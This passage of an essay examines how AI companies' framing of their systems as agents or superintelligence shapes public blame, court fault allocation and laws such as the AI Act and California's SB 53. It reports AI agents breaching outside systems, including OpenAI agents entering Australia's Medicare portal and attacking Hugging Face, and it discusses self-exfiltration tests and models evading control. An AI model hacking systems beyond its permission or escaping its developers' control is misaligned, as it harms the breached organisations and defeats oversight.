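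Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade press article, notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. If only the company knows about an incident, it also chooses how the incident is first described.

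Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The Anadolu Agency's headline, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, again has the models doing the damage. Information Age's report on the October hearing described Anthropic as a company that "has also seen misaligned AI agents hack other organisations' websites". The agents were Anthropic's own, so "seen" makes the company sound like a bystander. A journalist chose that word, which suggests that this way of describing harm doesn't depend on company press officers.

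### Whom people blame

An experiment about art provides some of the most direct evidence on the effect of describing AI as an agent. In 2018, Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. Christie's had said that the picture was "not the product of a human mind", but a Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and sold it, apparently after lightly adapting code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who received none of the money.

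In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read one of two versions of a story about AI-generated art. One described an artist who used AI as a tool, and the other described an AI artist with human-like qualities. Readers of the human-like version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the algorithm, and less to the human artist. When the story ended with a fine for breaking copyright law, they wanted the technologist to pay more of it and the artist less.

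This complicates the critics' argument, because people held the AI's user less responsible and its maker more responsible when the AI was described as an agent. OpenAI both made and used the models in the 2026 incidents, so the experiment can't show whether the word "rogue" helped the company.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found something closer to what critics fear. In the first study, 180 people read about AI failures based on real events, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among those involved. On average they gave the programmers 40 per cent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. This was only a correlation, so Joo then ran experiments. In one, some readers were told that the AI was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had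 a dog. Joo concluded that seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more, but was more cautious about whether it makes them blame the company less.

An AI's actions also affect who gets blamed, whatever people call the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and America to rate blame from 0 to 100 in a story about a user, an AI and a theft from bank accounts. When the user had ordered the theft, people gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to steal it, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. The scores hardly changed when the AI had also chosen the goal. If companies say that a system acts by itself, readers who believe them will probably judge it as people in the study judged the AI that chose to steal.

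In another version of the story, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. People saw the developer as a major cause of the theft and blamed the user less than before, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In these stories, though, the developer had always either skipped the safety tests or ignored their results. The researchers did not include a developer who had tested carefully and failed anyway, a case closer to how AI companies describe themselves.

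### Where the machine's share goes

Courts cannot hold an AI system liable, because it is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the share of fault that people assign to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a leaked manuscript, and to divide the fault among the victim, the company running the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned 65 per cent of the fault to a program that had deleted business data, and did not want to blame its company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

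The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors in the manuscript case gave identical answers the first time but very different ones the second. The last column assumes a $100,000 loss in a state that simply deducts the victim's share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
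| One juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The first of these jurors gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The next raised everyone else's share roughly in proportion, and the last cut the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had originally blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with some of the fault that might have gone to the company. If jurors are entitled to raise everyone's share in proportion, the number falls to 26 out of 95.

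The study had no group that answered twice without hearing about the law, so part of this shift may just be second thoughts. The jurors also answered alone online, without deliberating as a real jury would. Those who blamed the AI were hardly more inclined than others to see minds in machines, which doesn't fit Joo's results well. But Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about systems people use every day.

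### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's aircraft example, if an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognises, only the pilot is left to blame.

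*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, applies the idea to hospitals. A chatbot recommends medicines that are dangerous together, and a nurse whose job is to check its advice misses the mistake. The hospital blames the nurse, although she may be checking hundreds of recommendations a day from a system she didn't choose.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when her teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone in ten emergencies while an AI system limited some of them to six possible actions and others to one. People with one option did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than those with six did.

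Nobody had the nurse's role with OpenAI's agents. The nearest people were those who ran the websites. In August, before the public knew about Medicare, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, advised organisations with online services to prepare for AI agents that find weaknesses quickly. At the October hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. Both pieces of advice were sensible, because other people's agents will also try to get in. But Kwon's advice was uncomfortable to hear from the company whose agent got in. If jurors also think organisations should protect their websites better, a victim with a poorly protected website could lose part of its compensation.

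### The case for saying "agent"

Defenders of agent language can say it describes what happened. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face, and a headline such as "OpenAI attacks Hugging Face" would wrongly suggest that somebody had. People who protect computer networks also need to know that software can now carry out such attacks without instructions.

The word "agent" doesn't hide the company, since almost every headline includes OpenAI's name. When a tiger escapes, people ask what the zoo was doing, and a developer that admits its system "escaped" invites the same question. Coverage can also shift from the agent to the company over time. In September, Information Age wrote that an OpenAI agent had hacked the portal, but by November its headline was *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

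In law, someone else is usually responsible for an agent's actions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that American courts can add an employee's share of the fault to the employer's, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company that calls its program a digital worker might find that comparison used against it in court.

Describing AI systems as agents did not stop politicians from publicly questioning OpenAI or getting it to apologize. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). That investigation is weaker evidence because, according to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to how the incident was described.

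In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would target the company whatever its agent had done. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared the computer to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know it was loaded. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The simpler explanation is that Australian law had no offence that fitted and the government thought the harm was minor, though critics could see this as the machine taking the blame for its maker.

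## How has the framing shaped laws and official language?

Tony Burke's comparison to a loaded gun was his own, but other officials have taken their words from the AI companies. In a few cases, a phrase can be traced from a chief executive's testimony into a law.

The links between AI companies' framing and official texts vary a lot in strength. A link is documented if the official text quotes a company or repeats its wording, or if records show that officials relied on what the company told them. It is plausible if officials were listening to the company but could have got the idea elsewhere. The weakest links are cases where a company and a government said similar things at about the same time. Even a documented link shows only where the words came from, because a government may borrow a phrase for something it already planned to do.

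### Altman's three proposals

At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get the copies out of the company's computers. His third proposal was audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

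Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing where Altman proposed licensing, published a framework in September 2023 for a law under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced AI models. Congress never passed such a law. It is plausible that Altman influenced the framework, but Gary Marcus had also asked the senators for a new agency, and governments had been licensing medicines and aircraft for decades.

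Altman's other two ideas lasted longer. The test for self-replication appeared in European law, and the audits reappeared in the accord that Trump signed in 2026.

### Quoting the extinction statement

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. This is a documented link between the statement and official language, but she credited the statement to academics and experts as well as developers.

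Kayser-Bril notes that a few seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had accepted. He also says that she pushed a few months afterwards to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The second claim is less convincing, because the open resistance that autumn to binding rules for the most capable models came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, and the final Act contained such rules anyway. His claim about vocabulary is more convincing. He says that official lists of AI's risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society.

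The British government had changed its vocabulary earlier in 2023. In May, Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the statement after the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June he announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration.

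The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but does not mention extinction. It says that "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The companies clearly had the prime minister's attention, but their influence on the text is plausible but not established, because officials also took advice from academics, and researchers were worrying about alignment before companies sold chatbots.

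### One phrase on its way into the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no category for a model that could do almost anything. The final Act of 2024 added one, with extra duties for developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

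One example of systemic risk in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, can be traced to the Senate hearing.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony | Test whether a model can "self-replicate" |
| July 2023 | Promises by seven American companies to the White House | Watch for the capacity of models to make copies of themselves or "self-replicate" |
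| October 2023 | Code of conduct of the G7 group of rich democracies | Risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
| June 2024 | Recital 110 of the AI Act | The same words as the G7 code |

The recital also repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control" and cites "international approaches" as the source of its list. A documented path therefore runs from promises that companies helped to write, through a diplomatic text, into European law. The first step is less certain, because the White House negotiated those promises with the companies and the public record does not show who suggested the line about copying. The idea may not have started with a company, since OpenAI had outside researchers run that test on GPT-4.

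The companies' warnings probably influenced the wording more than the decision to regulate. European governments had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, months before the extinction statement, and ChatGPT gave them good reason to keep it. The recital also lists models that copy themselves alongside discrimination, disinformation and invasions of privacy, which is evidence against the claim that talk of runaway machines pushed present harms out of European law.

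### "Already next year"

In May 2025, at a conference on the European Union's budget, von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and now expected it "already next year". Critics asked for her evidence, and in November dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim. They said documents released by the Commission showed that the claim came from public remarks by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which they called marketing.

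If the scientists described the documents correctly, this link is documented and is the most awkward one for a government. When von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, her audience knew whom she was quoting, but here she presented a forecast by three executives, each with a commercial interest, as what "we" expected, at an event about how to spend public money.

The forecast could still be right, since executives see their own results early. But it is hard to judge because she didn't explain what would count as approaching human reasoning. For example, it is unclear whether a machine that wins mathematics prizes but cannot run a school canteen would qualify.

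### California and New York

On 29 September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. Its opening findings record a concern that these models could cause catastrophes through misuse or malfunction, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed events, such as help making a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

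The findings mention an expert group that Newsom set up after he vetoed an earlier bill. The group's report relied partly on what the companies had published about the growing abilities of their own models. The findings also note that large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law now requires the biggest ones to do so. Both links between the companies and the law are documented, though in the second case the state adopted the companies' practice more than their rhetoric.

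California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. In principle, the rule could apply to a company that invents a danger to impress investors as well as one that hides a real danger, although a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a forecast was false.

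New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, if they came from weapons of mass destruction or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The companies plausibly influenced New York's law, but mostly indirectly, through California.

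Neither law mentions superhuman machines or human extinction as such. Legislators kept the idea of a system that escapes control but tied it to casualties and dollar amounts that a court can measure. Lawyers took a similar approach when OpenAI and Microsoft needed a workable definition of AGI.

### Why Trump renamed AI

Exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders and then signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order also makes it government policy not to "acknowledge" the old terms wherever it applies. According to the full text printed by Hindustan Times, agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical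 documents.

The order's stated reason for the new name is accuracy. It credits American scientists with naming the field seventy years ago, and argues that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" at the time. It says the new name better "captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implied simply imitating or automating human intelligence.

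That history is wrong. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They greatly underestimated how long this would take, but their aims were not too modest.

MeriTalk reported that Trump explained the change on the morning of the order by saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." A week earlier he had told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won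 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. The poll helped to settle the official name, and the order mentions no other consultation.

Journalists generally say instead that Trump wanted to improve AI's image because many Americans had come to dislike it. Another Hindustan Times article, *Trump says SEC could make it mandatory to call AI ‘Super Intelligence’*, reports that he floated the name to allay concerns raised by industry leaders, whose companies already favoured the term.

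Trump's remark that AI is "not artificial" closely resembles Altman's 2015 statement that there would be "nothing artificial" about superhuman machine intelligence. This is probably coincidence, since there is no sign that he had read Altman's post. It is more plausible that the industry influenced his choice of "super intelligence". Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman had made the word familiar, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted a week before the order that it was already a term of art. But no published account describes an executive proposing the new name.

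The order adopts only part of the creator framing. The name suggests a machine that is better than people, but the rest of the order presents AI as a very good tool. It contains no warnings, and it praises AI for what it lets Americans do, describing systems that "amplify human ingenuity".

### A definition that covers spam filters

The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, from 2020, covers machine-based systems that, for goals set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

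A filter that predicts which emails are junk fits that description, as does a program that recommends which bridges to inspect first. Under the order, a spam filter that an agency bought in 2021 now counts as Super Intelligence, a term researchers reserve for machines that nobody has built yet.

The White House seems to have known that the definition was too wide for its purpose. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition that "reflects the capabilities" praised in the opening section. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and list the other laws Congress would have to amend.

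If Kratsios keeps the wide definition, the term "Super Intelligence" won't indicate how capable a system is. If he narrows it to the most advanced systems, agencies will need another term for simpler ones such as spam filters, and the order bars them from using "artificial intelligence."

The 60 days ran out on Saturday 28 November. By early December no proposed definition appeared to have been made public.

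### What has happened since

Agencies started to use the term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials adopted it, according to *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, an article in the Indian Tamil-language outlet Maalaimalar. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

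The clearest example of the new language is a Department of Justice memorandum of 13 October, which set up the department's Super Intelligence Task Force. The department announced the task force on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the American law firm Bracewell, quotes the memorandum at length. The task force will recommend priorities for preventing "the misuse of SI", organise cases "involving SI", and advise on laws that promote "SI innovation without burdensome regulation". It will also take over the work of an *Artificial* Intelligence Task Force that the department had announced in January. Bracewell keeps "SI" when quoting the government but writes "AI" in its own sentences.

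A prosecutor now has to read "misuse of SI" as including a fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot to write emails. The memorandum works well enough if everybody mentally replaces "SI" with "AI". But the renaming has also put "super intelligence" next to words like "misuse" and "threats", which is a strange result if the aim was to make the technology sound friendlier. Clayton's duties, for example, include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, which also quotes the president calling him an "AI czar".

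Trump has tried to push the name beyond the government. In October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" On 28 November, the day the deadline for a definition passed, he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept using "artificial". He added that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory".

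The September order can't do that, because it binds executive agencies and not independent regulators, companies or the press. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the SEC could tell companies that other terms might mislead investors, or have its staff question firms whose filings use them. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could sue, arguing that the First Amendment protects them from compelled speech. The White House and the SEC gave no details. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine Reason, who thought the president was policing language just as he had accused progressives of doing.

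If Atkins succeeded, Anthropic, whose listing papers warned of existential risks from advanced AI, would have to warn investors about advanced "Super Intelligence" instead, which seems unlikely to calm anyone.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the new name changes how people feel about the technology. The experiments on wording suggest that it won't have much effect by itself. Industry leaders have been slow to adopt it, with the main exception of Elon Musk, who corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a recent White House event.

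### The accord signed the same day

Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement, on 29 September. The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but that nobody can enforce it in court.

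The link to a company is well documented here, though the sources are anonymous. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea for the pledge came from Zuckerberg. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he had sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before, and the two had discussed concerns about regulating AI. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the companies could agree on, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Politico confirmed this with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

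So the company that says least about danger wrote the first draft of the government's main statement about it. The accord asks each company for four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
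- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The controls include a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This seems clearly to be a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which probably influenced the official text more than ten years of warnings had.

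The accord includes the third of Altman's 2023 proposals, an outside auditor, but not the licence or the agency. It does not create a government auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who checks it and how. White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) already records a promise of outside security testing before release, partly by independent experts, in areas including biosecurity and cybersecurity. The 2026 accord asks companies to monitor models "during training and deployment", which is better in one way, since OpenAI's agents caused trouble before their release. It also adds the board committee.

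The four layers would not have helped the people who ran Australia's Medicare website much, because they send bad news up to the company's own directors and don't require the company to tell victims, regulators or the public. California's law does require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The accord came with no penalties or timetable, though its signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December, after a meeting between the companies and the government, the White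 House announced that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the board oversight to start by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

### The same machine, three policies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

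| Text | What it takes from the picture of superhuman AI | What it does about it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Models that may copy themselves or slip out of control, among other risks | Extra duties for the most capable models | Binding law |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A model that evades its developer and causes a catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports | Binding law |
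| Executive order, 2026 | Extraordinary ability, without the danger | A grander name | Binds executive agencies |
| White House accord, 2026 | Ability that needs watching | Companies arrange their own checks | None in law |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025, and the Sanders bill | A machine that nobody may be able to control | A ban | None unless Congress acts |

The belief that AI is or will be superhuman evidently does not lead governments to any one policy. A politician who wants growth can take it as a reason to hurry, while one who fears catastrophe can take it as a reason to stop. The six companies that signed the accord concluded instead that they should be trusted to check their own work. People who argue that the creator framing leads to regulation can find support in official texts, and so can people who argue that it prevents regulation.

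The policies seem to differ in how much the people writing them think there is to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically, with two rival states that either race to build superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster. In a simplified version with evenly matched rivals, a safe victory counts as 1 and defeat as 0. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses will almost certainly win unless disaster strikes first, so racing is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the loss a disaster would cause.

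If leaders think a disaster would be about as bad as victory is good, racing is worth 0.70 and they race. If they think it would be three times as bad, racing is worth 0.40 and they are better off pausing, as long as they trust the other side to pause too. With that trust, pausing becomes the better choice once they think a disaster would be about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. In the full model, a state that is behind may still race when the state ahead would rather stop.

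Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on how much harm they think a disaster would do, and that this perceived harm is rising. Their paper is a preprint, two of them work for the institute that published the call for a ban, and no government makes decisions with a formula like theirs. But if they are even roughly right, official language matters, because a state that describes superintelligence only as promise and potential is treating the harm from a disaster as zero.

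The renaming has also made a ban harder to discuss, because Sanders and Trump now use the same word for different things. A law banning "superintelligence" would need its own definition, since the one in the September order is broad enough to cover the government's spam filters.

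## Does the framing concentrate power in the companies?

The White House accord lets six AI companies choose their own auditors. Critics of the creator framing would call that predictable, because governments will rely on a machine's makers if they believe the machine is extraordinary and only its makers understand it. In June 2026, Meredith Whittaker of Signal listed growing concentrations of power among the harms AI is already causing, according to The Star.

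A company can gain one kind of power while losing another, so power over the rules, over what people believe about AI, and over rivals and other countries need separate tests. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and five months later the US government was trying to drive it out of federal work.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture happens when firms bend regulation to serve themselves. They usually do this by accepting rules that cost every firm about the same amount, which a large firm can easily afford and a small one can't. Suppose that complying with a new AI law costs any developer $5 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its sales on compliance, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half.

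The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation of this kind in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He used a comparison that the economist Bruce Yandle had introduced forty years earlier. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because it removed their legal competition for a day. Andreessen applied the comparison to Prohibition and then to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source developers.

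Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He points out that those banks are now much larger. In a podcast interview the next month, he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). A spokesperson for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to say which companies he meant.

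One strength of the argument is that it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Andreessen says that the Baptists can be right about the danger and still provide cover for other people's profits. But the growth of the banks after Dodd-Frank doesn't show that the law caused it. He also stretches the idea a long way by counting researchers at universities and think tanks as Bootleggers because they draw a salary. A professor who studies AI risk may have a reason to exaggerate it, but she gains nothing from shutting out start-ups.

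The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, pointed out that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit his argument. AI is "a computer program like any other" when Andreessen wants to dismiss the danger, but the AI tutor he promises every child is infinitely patient and compassionate. He therefore criticizes the companies for frightening people about a superhuman entity while promoting a kind one himself.

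### The accusations since 2023

Andrew Ng made a similar charge in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that licensing AI would "crush innovation" (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency five months earlier, so Ng had a real proposal to object to. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. That is a good defense of his own motives, but it doesn't explain why Google or OpenAI might repeat the warning.

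The same week, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and warned that a small number of companies could end up controlling AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that on another occasion he blamed a "superiority complex" in companies that think only they can be trusted. Lobbying and a superiority complex are different explanations, though they could lead to the same law.

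On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, criticized Anthropic in response to Jack Clark's "mysterious creature" speech. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

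Sacks and Amodei argued again in August 2026. Sacks said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or spending on training. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He wrote that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though chains probably find the food safety rules there easier to meet than family businesses do.

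Most of the accusers have money or careers at stake too. Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and his firm invests in start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist. LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving away its models and attacking rivals that didn't, and now has his own company, AMI Labs, which is betting on a different kind of AI, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. These interests don't refute the accusers' charge or Anthropic's warnings, but a reader who discounts one side's statements because of its interests should also discount the other's.

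### Who backed which bill

If the companies were using fear to get rules that only they could meet, they would probably have supported such rules when legislators offered them. California's legislature passed bills that test this in three successive years.

| Bill | Support from industry | Opposition from industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Newsom vetoed it |
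| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic, late in the session | Trade groups; OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it | Newsom signed it |
| SB 813 (2026) | OpenAI | Business Software Alliance | Newsom signed it |

SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hardly any start-up spent that much, so the bill would have burdened the same companies that Andreessen accused of wanting regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it, and legislators then replaced criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers, according to TechYes. Amodei afterwards told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI stayed opposed, although its chief executive had asked Congress for stricter rules the year before.

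Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, took a narrower bill directly to the major AI companies the next year. Anthropic endorsed the resulting bill, SB 53, only in the last days of the session (meetrajeshwar, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*). SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the invented example, the start-up with $10 million in sales would therefore pay nothing, and by the time it grew large enough to be covered, the $5 million would be 1 per cent of its sales. So the law doesn't do what Sacks said Anthropic was trying to do. It did cost Anthropic less than it might have, because the company was already publishing the kind of safety framework the law requires.

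OpenAI's position in 2025 was more ambiguous. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued against state-by-state rules, but when Newsom signed SB 53, the company praised it as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", provided California implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

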